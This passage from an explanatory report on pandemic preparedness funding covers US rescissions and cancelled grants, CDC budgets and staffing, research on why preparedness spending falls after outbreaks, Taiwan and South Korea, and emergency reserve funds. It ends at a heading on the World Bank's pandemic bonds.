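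In the fiscal 2024 negotiations, party leaders agreed in January to rescind another $6.1 billion in COVID-19 money, mostly from the health department. The damage was probably smaller than the sum suggests. In *Rescissions*, an explainer for local health officials, Van de Vate (2024) expected most of the money to come from grants that states had already returned unspent. Axios reported that the spending package released in March cancelled $4.3 billion in pandemic funds while adding $15 million for the national stockpile and $65 million for the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and tests used against a biological or similar threat.

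Van de Vate also reassured health departments that it was "extremely rare" for the federal government to ask for awarded grants back. A rescission normally cancels only funds that an agency has not yet committed, but that limit failed to protect awarded grants a year later.

### Cancelled grants and contracts in 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments. Congress had appropriated the money and CDC and other agencies had awarded it, but the recipients had not yet spent it. The Department of Health and Human Services ended the grants itself, without asking Congress to rescind the money, and gave as its reason that the pandemic was over.

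Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the cancellations. They pointed out that Congress had reviewed the COVID-19 accounts in 2023, rescinded some of the money, and left these grants in place. Mary McElroy, a federal judge in Rhode Island, blocked the cancellations in those states in April and extended the order in May while the case continued. The order did not cover other states, so whether a health department kept its money depended partly on whether its state's attorney general had joined the lawsuit.

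The protection may also be weaker in future cases. In a provisional ruling on NIH research grants in August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to grant cancellations mostly belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can order the government to pay compensation after a programme has closed, but it generally cannot order the government to keep the programme running.

The administration cancelled vaccine research contracts the same year. In May it ended an award of about $590 million, made that January, for Moderna to develop pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5N1. In August it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on vaccines that use messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. These decisions weakened the ability to respond quickly to a new virus, because manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines within weeks.

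The White House also left its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy vacant. Congress had created the office in December 2022 to coordinate preparedness across the government, and it opened the following year. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council and might have filled the gap, resigned in July 2025. The statute establishing the office remained in force, but the president could still leave it unstaffed.

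### The administration's case

In March 2025 the health department announced a reorganisation that would shrink its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. It said that part of the reduction would save $1.8 billion a year. It described the cuts at CDC as a return to the agency's core mission of preparing for and responding to epidemics. Critics in Congress had earlier made a similar argument, complaining that CDC had spread into too many fields.

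The department said of the cancelled grants that it would no longer waste billions of dollars on a pandemic that Americans had moved on from. The federal public health emergency had ended almost two years earlier, in May 2023, and a government is entitled to ask why it is still spending emergency money. But Congress had deliberately made some of the American Rescue Plan money usable beyond COVID-19, and health departments were using pandemic grants for general disease tracking and laboratory work, which the end of the emergency gave less reason to cancel.

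Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. defended ending the mRNA projects on scientific grounds, arguing that the vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and that the money should go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Protection against COVID-19 infection does fade within months, but protection against severe illness and death lasted longer and was the vaccines' main benefit in the pandemic. There is therefore still a case for being ready to produce a vaccine quickly.

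The administration's budget proposals only partly support the claim about core functions. For fiscal 2026 it proposed cutting CDC's funding by 53 percent from its 2024 level, according to Trust for America's Health. Its fiscal 2027 proposal to keep or increase funding for immunisation, data systems and some surveillance of infectious diseases fits the stated aim, but the substantial cuts it proposed to state and local preparedness conflict with it.

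### A steady budget and a smaller agency

Congress rejected most of the cuts the president requested for 2026 and gave CDC about $9.1 billion, almost the same as in fiscal 2025. That was a considerable success for the ordinary budget process in a year without a pandemic emergency.

By May 2026, CDC nevertheless had about 3,600 fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024, a fall of roughly 28 percent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). These figures imply that the agency shrank from nearly 13,000 people to a little over 9,000.

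A flat appropriation can hide such a loss of staff because CDC distributes much of its money as grants. Its staff write the grant terms, approve the awards, advise health departments and run the reference laboratories. With fewer staff, the same grant money may arrive late or come without technical help. Grant interruptions and delays continued in 2026. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that money "on a line in a funding document" might not stay there. A health department that doubts it will receive next year's grant will hesitate to hire, even if the money eventually comes.

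*Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies at Risk* (2026), from Trust for America's Health, also found wide differences in how ready the states were. The staffing figures do not show how much more slowly CDC would respond to an outbreak, and some of the people who left worked on chronic disease or administration. But the fall in staffing is too large to attribute to unrelated programmes without evidence.

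The executive can also withhold money that Congress has voted, a practice called impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose a rescission, or cancellation, and hold the money for 45 calendar days, not counting any adjournment of Congress longer than three days. If Congress has not approved the proposal by then, the president must release the money. In August 2025 Congress's auditors concluded that NIH had broken this law by withholding research funds earlier in the year.

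Later that month the administration tried a pocket rescission, proposing to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the holding period ended. Health and aid groups had already sued over withheld aid. In September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion while the litigation continued, saying that the 1974 act probably barred the groups' suit. The order was provisional, and little of the money was for pandemics.

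The method still matters for preparedness because it could be used on any appropriation about to expire. Money that lasts for many years is harder to withhold this way, but Congress has more time to rescind it. Whatever the deadline, grants and contracts can still be cancelled after agencies have committed the money and both of those risks have passed, as happened in 2025.

The fiscal 2027 request would cut funding for functions historically housed at CDC and its sister agency for toxic substances by about $2.86 billion, or 31 percent. It would also abolish the mandatory Prevention and Public Health Fund. Congress had not decided on the request when Trust for America's Health analysed it in September 2026. The group wanted $11.58 billion for CDC instead, and warned that flat funding and further staff losses could weaken the agency even if Congress refused the cuts again.

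### The 2026 budget estimate for vaccines and drugs

In July 2026 the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department responsible for medical countermeasures, estimated that countermeasures would need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 (*Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, 2026). Flat funding would leave a gap of $33.5 billion for countermeasures alone.

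| Agency or programme | Estimated need, 2025–2029, millions | With flat funding, millions | Gap, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority | $37,144 | $9,282 | $27,862 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $8,224 | $3,979 | $4,244 |
| National Institutes of Health | $17,137 | $16,840 | $297 |
| CDC | $3,185 | $2,069 | $1,116 |
| Food and Drug Administration | $1,198 | $1,198 | $0 |

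The estimate uses the sums Congress enacted for 2025, $6.7 billion in total, and the president's request for 2026. The flat column repeats that request, rather than the 2025 sums, through 2029. The choice barely affects the overall gap, since repeating the 2025 sums for all five years gives almost the same total. It does affect how the gap is divided, because the 2026 request included less than the 2025 budget for the development authority and the stockpile, and more for NIH.

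Flat funding appears to cover half of the five-year need only because the total includes the first two years, which are the same in both columns. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* isolates the last three years, for which flat funding would supply about $20 billion, or 37 percent, of the estimated $53.5 billion needed.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap. It pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through late trials and into production. Its estimated need rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. No agency could easily spend nearly eight times as much from one year to the next, and Congress is very unlikely to provide the money. The estimate comes from the agencies that would receive the funding, and ASPR states that it does not account for competing priorities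 or replace the president's budget request. The estimate is $4 billion lower than in the previous edition, partly because officials scaled back their plans for several anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products.

The law requires a new edition by 15 March every year. The previous one reached Congress in March 2024, so the government submitted none in 2025 and was four months late in 2026. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan did not set clear priorities among the agencies, which would matter most if Congress provided only part of the money.

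The estimate appeared during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and shortly after an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents and which can cause fatal lung or kidney disease. Critics cited both outbreaks as reasons to reverse the preparedness cuts, but it is unclear whether either led to new funding. ASPR planned to start developing products against Bundibugyo virus, which is related to Zaire Ebola virus and has no licensed vaccine or treatment, "as needed" during the response. The estimate deliberately excludes supplemental and mandatory funds, so readers cannot tell from it whether this work would receive extra money or compete with existing projects for funding.

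### The European Union's health programme

The European Union also expanded its health budget after COVID-19 through EU4Health, which funds crisis preparedness as well as work on cancer, health systems and other areas. Its initial budget was about €5.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, compared with about €450 million for the previous seven-year health programme.

In February 2024, EU governments and the European Parliament took €1 billion from EU4Health, about 19 percent of its original budget, to help pay for aid to Ukraine and other new priorities. In American terms this was an offset, and it limits the programme's retention rate to about 81 percent. They made the cut by revising the plan that sets the EU's main spending limits for seven years at a time. Revising the plan requires the agreement of every member government and Parliament's consent, which should make a programme inside it safer than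 an American grant that Congress votes on each year.

The seven-year plan may have limited the cut, though it did not prevent it. EU4Health still had more than nine times its predecessor's budget, and most of the increase remained in the fourth year. In July 2025, however, the European Commission proposed ending the separate programme after 2027 and moving its work into a much larger fund for economic competitiveness. Preparedness would have to compete with other aims for money from a shared budget, as infectious disease research in Hong Kong has since 2011.

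## Why spending falls in quiet years

Even if voters disliked paying for prevention, that alone would not explain the cycle of panic and neglect, because preparedness budgets would stay low all the time. Something must also change between an outbreak and the quiet years after it to make spending surge and then decline.

### Voters

The best-known evidence for blaming voters comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up three years of spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They then checked whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen, after adjusting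 for disaster damage, lasting differences between counties and the national result.

Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness (both in January 2008 dollars).

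The low spending on preparedness was expensive. In these data, 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1 percent less damage in the next cycle. Because damage was so much larger than preparedness spending, each extra dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle, with a wide margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. Including later savings, Healy and Malhotra estimated a total of about $15, assuming 4 percent interest and a 6 percent yearly loss in the value of the investment. That total is an average, so the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects.

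Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. This matters for preparedness because almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes. Several simple versions of voter short-sightedness fit the data poorly. Spending in the year before an election won no more votes than earlier spending, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better than long ones.

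Malhotra later applied the finding to pandemics, arguing in Good Authority, a political science website for the public, that politicians gain little from preparing for them. That is plausible, but the study covered storms, floods, earthquakes and similar events. The only health department budget account it included was the Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund, which it counted as relief even though the fund has also paid for preparedness.

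Voters could also have good reasons for withholding their support. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. Voters in the model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect most of them and would punish one who spent more. For example, if a mayor proposes an expensive flood wall, residents cannot easily tell whether the town needs it or the mayor wants to give friends the contract. If they treat high spending as a sign of corruption, even an honest mayor will avoid it.

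A laboratory experiment supports part of this argument. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022), the political scientist Talbot Andrews says she and her colleagues gave students real money and put them in groups facing simulated disasters. Leaders knew what prevention cost and could exaggerate it to the others. When leaders stood to profit from overpayment, the other students trusted them less and contributed less. Andrews suggests committing funds to a specific plan in advance, and cites an Oklahoma mayor who embezzled $4 million of vaguely described disaster prevention money. The experiment involved only thirty students, so it suggests that distrust can reduce support but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

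In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report strong support for prevention in a much larger survey, of 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. The electoral benefit of spending more on prevention was 3.3 times that of spending more on relief. Even among Republicans and people with little trust in government, most said the government should have spent more before COVID-19 on preparing for a pandemic.

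These answers count against Gailmard and Patty's prediction that voters punish extra prevention spending. Respondents also did not find possible corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the governor in the survey was hypothetical, with no ties to construction firms that might profit, and people are often more generous in surveys than at the polls. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Voters had approved nine of the eleven that legislatures put on general election ballots (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. The difference means little with so few measures, and some of the votes followed recent disasters, but the result does not suggest hostility to prevention.

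The survey and the election study may both be right. Survey respondents were told what each governor had done, whereas voters in a real election are much more likely to have heard about relief than about preparedness, because relief arrives while the disaster is in the news. Healy and Malhotra found that large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, but they had no measure of media coverage. Politicians also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to fund preparedness or publicise it. Voters' ignorance of preparedness spending is therefore a better explanation than opposition to it.

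### Public attention

Changes in public attention can help explain both the surge in spending and the decline. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on environmental policy. A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, become discouraged or bored, and turn to another issue. The original problem then gets much less attention, though interest occasionally revives.

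Pandemic preparedness fits this cycle fairly well. The cost that people discover late is the yearly cost of keeping preparedness programs running. Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through the cycle when most people did not suffer from it day to day and it offered little continuing drama. Both are true of an outbreak that has ended. He also expected such problems to arise from social arrangements that benefit many people, which describes pollution better than a new virus.

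Public concern about flood protection can fade quickly, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, a year after the storm, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, according to Healy and Malhotra. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters called hurricane protection the top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had led to a federal plan to strengthen the city's levees by 1978. The government later moved the completion date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

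Public support for pandemic prevention seems to have fallen much less than funding did. Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in 2023, when COVID-19 no longer dominated the news. On a 100-point scale, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points and support for more relief by 3.0, but respondents still put prevention well ahead of relief. That same year, Congress rescinded pandemic money and declined to adopt the president's $20 billion preparedness request. Such a small drop in public support can hardly explain those decisions. Legislators and journalists may have lost more interest than the public did, or people may have kept their opinions but stopped pressing for action.

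Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes a society creates when concern is high often survive after interest fades. Hong Kong's Centre for Health Protection and Canada's public health agency are examples. Permanent staff can keep working on a problem the public has forgotten, although a legislature can still cut the agency's budget.

### Budget rules

Spending can fall after a surge without anyone deciding to cut it, because emergency money expires. Supporters of preparedness then have to win a second vote to replace that money, usually with less public attention than they had for the first.

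Spending caps make that second vote harder. In August 2011 Congress capped discretionary spending for ten years but exempted anything that it and the president designated as an emergency. Under such a cap, a billion dollars in emergency money for an outbreak takes nothing from other programmes, whereas a lasting increase in CDC's base budget has to come out of other programmes' budgets. This encourages Congress to wait for an emergency and then fund preparedness temporarily.

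The caps law also led to automatic cuts in March 2013, known as sequestration, which took about 5 percent from most domestic programmes with yearly funding, regardless of their importance. CDC's state and local preparedness grant fell by $34 million that year and regained almost all of it in 2014. The cut accounts for only about 8 percent of the grant's nominal fall from its 2003 peak. Congress had made roughly nine-tenths of that reduction by fiscal year 2011, before the caps existed. It made its deepest cut to the hospital grant in 2014, after agreeing to relax the caps. The caps may have slowed the recovery of both grants, but they did not start the decline.

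The search for offsets does more damage in quiet years, when few people outside an agency would notice the loss. Legislators who need savings will be drawn to the unspent balances of slow-moving preparedness programmes, because cancelling them doesn't close hospitals or put current employees out of work. Congress has also repeatedly used the Prevention and Public Health Fund to pay for other things.

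Budget procedure determines when preparedness funding falls and which accounts lose most, but it does not explain why legislators keep those procedures or so seldom vote to replace expired funding. Preparedness funding also fell in Canada and the European Union, whose budget rules are quite different.

### Shared benefits

Each government can also hope that another will pay. Fan and colleagues give the example of protective equipment for people who collect bat droppings from a cave in Liberia. If the equipment prevents a pandemic, people in Egypt, Japan and Uruguay benefit, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists call pandemic prevention a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

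Suppose a surveillance network costs a country $10 million a year and prevents $6 million in expected losses at home and $20 million abroad (all invented figures). The world would gain from the network, but the country would lose $4 million by paying for it. Every government in that position would prefer to let its neighbours build the networks.

The free-riding argument is weaker if the domestic benefit of preparedness exceeds its cost. Fan and colleagues point out that laboratories, surveillance and trained staff bring large benefits to the country that pays for them, so free riding cannot be the whole explanation. They think elections, tight budgets and divided responsibility may matter more. Cuts to the two American grants support their doubts. Most of the benefit of a prepared hospital in Ohio stays in the United States, but Congress cut the hospital grant even more deeply than the state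 and local one.

Free riding helps explain the timing of international contributions. Preventing or containing an outbreak protects every country. Once a pandemic is widespread, Fan and colleagues note, a country keeps most of the benefit of treating its own patients and slowing transmission at home. A government therefore has a stronger selfish reason to spend during a pandemic than before one. It may also expect foreign help in an emergency, because an unchecked outbreak would harm its neighbours too.

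### How uneven funding weakens preparedness

An invented example separates the effect of timing from the effect of the total spent. Suppose that a country's capacity to handle outbreaks loses 15 percent of its value each year as staff leave, skills fade and equipment wears out. One unit of money buys one unit of new capacity. One government spends one unit every year, and another spends ten units at once every ten years. Once the pattern has settled, each funding cycle begins and ends at the same level. For the government that spends once a decade, capacity just after a payment is:

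10 ÷ (1 − 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 12.5

Ten years of losses then reduce it to about 2.5. With yearly spending, the corresponding sum is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, which falls to 5.7 before the next payment. The averages in the table cover the whole cycle.

| Spending pattern | Highest capacity | Lowest capacity | Average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit every year | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Ten units once a decade | 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
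| Half a unit every year and five units once a decade | 9.6 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Ten units once a decade, with the last five buying half as much | 9.3 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The first two governments spend the same amount and have the same average capacity. But for just over half of each decade, the one that spends all at once has less capacity than the steady one ever has. If outbreaks struck at random, some would hit that government while its capacity was still high. But when an outbreak triggers the payment, it always strikes at the end of a quiet period, when capacity is lowest.

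The third row is closer to the American pattern, in which a shrinking base budget continues between surges, and it shows why even a modest yearly grant is valuable. The last row adds diminishing returns. In a surge, every health department tries to hire the same few specialists and buy from the same suppliers, so the last dollars buy less than the first. If the last five units of spending buy only half as much, average capacity falls by a quarter. Added capacity also brings diminishing benefits, since a region's fifth laboratory usually adds less protection than its first, so the surplus just after a surge cannot fully make up for the shortage later.

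Hiring delays move the lowest point in capacity into the outbreak. If new staff take two years to recruit and train, the government that spends once a decade has capacity of about 3.4 when the outbreak begins and the money arrives, which falls to 2.5 before the new staff are ready. Under steady funding, some recruits are always finishing their training, and capacity stays between 5.7 and 6.7. A funding surge can help even less if the money expires before the new staff start work.

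The 15 percent rate is only an illustration. A laboratory building can last for decades, but a team of disease investigators may break up within a year of losing its grant. The rate also affects the estimated return on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra took their 6 percent rate from research on the physical capital of American manufacturers. At 15 percent, their method would give total savings of about $7 per dollar spent instead of $15. Preparedness that depends mainly on people may therefore have a lower long-run return than a levee, and may lose more when funding stops.

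### When a cut is justified

The opposing argument is that much of the decline after a surge is appropriate. In the example, a government with no capacity could reach the steady programme's 6.7 units by spending 6.7 units in the first year, and would then need only one unit a year to replace losses. Its budget would fall by 85 percent without reducing preparedness, so a large fall in spending is not by itself evidence of neglect.

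Some American cuts fit this pattern. Congress had no reason to repeat the 2003 smallpox supplement indefinitely, or to pay twice for developing the same cell-based flu vaccines. Risk estimates can change too. Governments had feared that H5N1 would begin to spread easily between people, but it did not do so after 2005, and officials could reasonably spend less on that threat.

Surge budgets also contain waste, because officials have to buy quickly while everyone else is buying. The British health department spent £12.1 billion (nominal) on protective equipment in 2020–21 and wrote off £8.7 billion of its value. More than half of the write-off reflected a later fall in market prices, a loss officials could hardly have avoided during the shortage. But some of the equipment was unusable or unsuitable for the health service, and it would have been foolish to continue buying at that rate.

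Money for preparedness could also be spent on other things. A health department that keeps a large outbreak team idle may have to close a vaccination clinic, and there is a strong case for spending on diseases that kill people every year. Healy and Malhotra say they do not know the best balance between preparedness and relief. Their results suggest that the American government spent too little on preparing for natural disasters, but not that every preparedness programme should get more money.

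Whether a decline is neglect depends mainly on whether the remaining budget covers the cost of keeping the useful part of the surge working. A justified cut ends purchases and temporary jobs but leaves enough money for maintenance, replacements and core staff. Officials should be able to say where spending will settle and which capacity they intend to give up. Exercises and response times should also hold steady. Neglect is more likely when spending falls below replacement cost, when the savings simply go to something unrelated, or when nobody checks what the country can still do.

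By that standard, the long decline of the American state and local grant looks mostly like neglect. The end of the smallpox supplement accounts for $100 million of the $416 million nominal fall between 2003 and 2013. The remaining cuts were spread over many years, with no agreed level at which the grant would settle, while inflation raised the cost of the same staff. Some of these cuts may still have been reasonable, since the grant also paid for new equipment in its first years. CDC's totals do not show how much, because they combine purchases with running costs.

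### Taiwan and South Korea

Some governments maintain preparedness through quiet years. In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) argues that governments prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites have a strong motive and the state can carry out the work. Taiwan and South Korea, which both suffered badly from one coronavirus and responded quickly to the next, are useful tests of whether this argument extends to pandemics.

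In 2003 SARS spread through hospitals in Taiwan, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. The health minister resigned. Over the next few years Taiwan built a national command centre for health emergencies, designated hospitals for infectious diseases and kept stocks of protective equipment. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan. The government had about 44 million surgical masks in stock, fewer than two for each resident, so it soon banned exports, rationed masks and paid for new production lines.

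At the 15 percent rate in the example, less than a tenth of the capacity from a single surge in 2003 would have remained by then. Either Taiwan kept renewing much of what it had built, or its capacity decayed far more slowly. It had unusually strong reasons to keep renewing it. Its close travel links with mainland China exposed it to new outbreaks, and it could not rely on full access to the World Health Organization because it is not a member. Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who had become health minister during SARS, was vice-president when COVID-19 arrived.

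South Korea had a shorter gap between outbreaks, from MERS in 2015 to COVID-19 in 2020. MERS, a severe respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus, arrived with a returning traveller and spread mainly in hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government angered the public by releasing information slowly, and it replaced the health minister. It then raised the rank of the disease control agency's director, opened an emergency operations centre and hired more disease investigators. A new law allowed regulators to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. In early February 2020 they used it to approve the first commercial COVID-19 test, about two weeks after the country's first confirmed case.

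Less than five years separated MERS from COVID-19. At the example's 15 percent rate, almost half of South Korea's new capacity would have remained even without further spending. South Korea's success is therefore weaker evidence than Taiwan's that capacity can survive a long quiet period. The more expensive reforms had also moved slowly. When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea had not opened any of the regional infectious disease hospitals planned after MERS.

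Most of the evidence from both countries concerns institutions, laws and stockpiles, and does not establish that their preparedness budgets kept pace with inflation. People also remember these two countries because they did well in early 2020, so they are not a fair sample of places that have suffered an outbreak. Still, they show that a country can keep important parts of its preparedness through a quiet period. Canada also suffered from SARS and founded a new agency, yet its early warning network had weakened by 2019. A frightening outbreak was evidently not enough on its own to sustain preparedness, and Taiwan's continuing exposure to new diseases may have mattered as much as its memory of SARS.

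## Reserve funds released in an emergency

Emergency money often arrives after an outbreak has had time to spread. Congress took two months to approve money for H1N1 flu in 2009 and seven months for Zika in 2016, according to GAO's report on reserve funds, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Health officials told GAO that writing a request and getting it approved inside the government can take another two or three months before Congress sees it.

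A reserve fund avoids this delay by setting money aside beforehand. It needs a source of money, a trigger, someone to judge whether events meet the trigger, rules on what the money may buy, and a way to refill the fund afterwards. The table compares five funds on these points.

| Fund | Source of money | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted uses | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Emergency Fund, United States (1983) | Congress | A public health emergency of any kind, or a significant potential for one | Health secretary | Almost any immediate need | None since 1993 |
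| Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, United States (2018) | Congress | An infectious disease emergency, or an imminent one that could threaten Americans | Health secretary | Preventing, preparing for or responding to that emergency | Yearly appropriations, with large supplements in 2020 |
| Disaster Relief Fund, United States | Congress | A disaster or emergency declaration | President | Relief and rebuilding | Yearly appropriations and supplements |
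| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, World Bank (insurance from 2017 to 2020) | Investors and insurers, with donors paying the premiums | Fixed thresholds for deaths, spread, growth and time | An outside firm, using a formula | Outbreak response in poorer countries | A new bond issue, which never happened |
| Contingency Fund for Emergencies, World Health Organization (2015) | Voluntary donations | An outbreak or other health emergency | WHO officials | WHO's early response | More donations |

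All sums below are nominal unless described as inflation-adjusted.

### Two American health reserves

The older American fund, the Public Health Emergency Fund, has a broader purpose and can pay for the response to a hurricane or a chemical attack as well as an epidemic. But Congress has put money into it only twice, in 1987 and 1993. The health department last used it in 1993, for a hantavirus outbreak. By 2026 the fund held $56,508, according to Sekar.

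Congress adopted none of three proposals to revive the fund. One bill would have appropriated $5 billion, and another would have provided money whenever an emergency was declared. The Biden administration requested $50 million for fiscal 2024. The fund therefore continued to exist in law but had almost no money.

Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund two years after the slow response to Zika. It covers only infectious diseases, but it has received money in CDC's regular budget every year since 2019. By May 2023 it had received $800 million, including $600 million from two emergency laws passed after COVID-19 began. The table shows its history in millions of dollars.

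| Fiscal year | Regular appropriation | Supplemental appropriation | Committed by CDC | Balance at end of year, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2020 | 85 | 600 | 104.4 | 600.6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 17.8 | 593.4 |
| 2022 | 20 | 0 | 10.7 | 602.9 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0 | 77.9 by May | 560.5 in May |
| 2024 | 25 | 0 | Unknown | 550.5 in May |
| 2025 | 25 | 0 | Unknown | 522.5 |
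| 2026 | 25 | 0 | 107 released by June | 541.3 in March |

The figures up to 2023 come from GAO. The later appropriations and the 2026 balance come from Sekar's report, and the 2024 balance comes from an earlier edition of it. Congress had authorized a $30 million transfer out of the fund, which also lowered the 2020 balance.

The health secretary released money from the fund for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before he declared a public health emergency and more than six weeks before the first COVID-19 supplemental became law. CDC used the money for airport screening, quarantine and laboratory testing. It committed $104.4 million that year, close to the $105 million the fund had held before Congress added more. The original reserve was enough to pay for the first weeks of a pandemic at most.

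By May 2023, CDC had also committed $29.3 million to Ebola and $77.1 million to mpox. Officials credited the fund with helping to contain the 2021 Ebola outbreaks. That is plausible, but health workers also had an effective vaccine against that species of Ebola virus, so the fund's contribution is hard to measure.

The mpox response exposed a different problem, because officials preserved the reserve at the expense of preparedness for other threats. The secretary opened the fund in June 2022, nearly seven weeks before he declared an emergency, and CDC used it for testing and investigating cases. But the department took the $472 million it needed for vaccines from Project BioShield and a programme for radiological and nuclear countermeasures. The reserve ended that fiscal year with $602.9 million. The law lets CDC's director transfer reserve money to the account that then funded those programmes,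 so the reserve could apparently have covered at least part of the cost. Officials told GAO that they generally used the fund only when they had no other option, to preserve it for later threats.

In June 2026, CDC drew $107 million from the fund for Ebola work in Africa and the United States, according to its *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. This is the fund's largest known release for a single outbreak since COVID-19, and it exceeds four years of regular appropriations at the current rate. If nothing else has changed the balance since March, about $434 million remains.

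The same outbreak showed the advantage of having money available over relying on pledges. Donors had pledged $910 million to the response, but a month after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the affected countries had received less than $90 million, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026).

The reserve has survived fairly well between emergencies. Its money doesn't expire, and its balance fell only slightly in the year when Congress rescinded billions in other pandemic funds. CDC must notify the appropriations committees before using the reserve and send them spending plans, which may have helped maintain their trust. But the regular payments into it have not kept up with withdrawals and inflation. The balance fell by 13 percent between September 2020 and September 2025, or about 30 percent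 after adjusting for consumer prices.

The Trump administration requested no new money for the reserve in fiscal 2027, according to CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table*. Skipping one payment would do little harm while the balance is in the hundreds of millions. But if Congress keeps skipping payments, the fund will eventually be left with almost no money, like the one Congress created in 1983.

### The Disaster Relief Fund formula

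The Disaster Relief Fund, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is much larger, partly because budget law makes special room for it. When caps on discretionary spending are in force, Congress can add disaster money on top of them, up to a limit based on past funding. Since 2018 the limit has had three parts:

limit = average disaster funding over the previous ten years, without the highest and lowest years + 5 percent of emergency money for major disasters in that period + unused room from earlier years

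Suppose that disaster funding over ten years was $5, $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9, $10 and $40 billion. The average without the lowest and highest years is about $7.6 billion. If Congress also provided $50 billion in emergency money during the decade, the second part of the formula adds $2.5 billion. If there is no unused room to add, the limit is about $10.1 billion.

The formula sets how much Congress may add outside the caps, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. FEMA calculates its request separately, based on the average cost of ordinary disasters, the expected remaining costs of past catastrophes and an allowance for new ones. These estimates can be too low. In August 2023, when the fund was running short, FEMA paused many rebuilding projects to keep enough money for immediate relief.

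A history-based formula suits hurricanes and floods, which cost money every year, better than outbreaks, which are less regular. In the decade before fiscal 2020, Congress passed two large supplementals for outbreaks, $5.4 billion for Ebola and $1.1 billion for Zika. If it had applied the same formula to outbreaks in fiscal 2020, the average without the highest and lowest years would have been about $138 million. Adding 5 percent of the two supplementals gives roughly $460 million, or about 0.1 percent of what federal public health agencies then received for COVID-19.

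That would still have been more than 18 times the $25 million a year that Congress now gives CDC's reserve. The formula could work quite well for the smaller outbreaks that occur every few years, but it would not come close to paying for the response to a pandemic.

Public health agencies can't rely on the Disaster Relief Fund. The health department couldn't use it to respond to H1N1, Ebola in 2014 or Zika, because the fund depends on a presidential declaration under a law written mainly for natural disasters. President Trump made such declarations for COVID-19, but only from March 2020, seven weeks after CDC's reserve opened.

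### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

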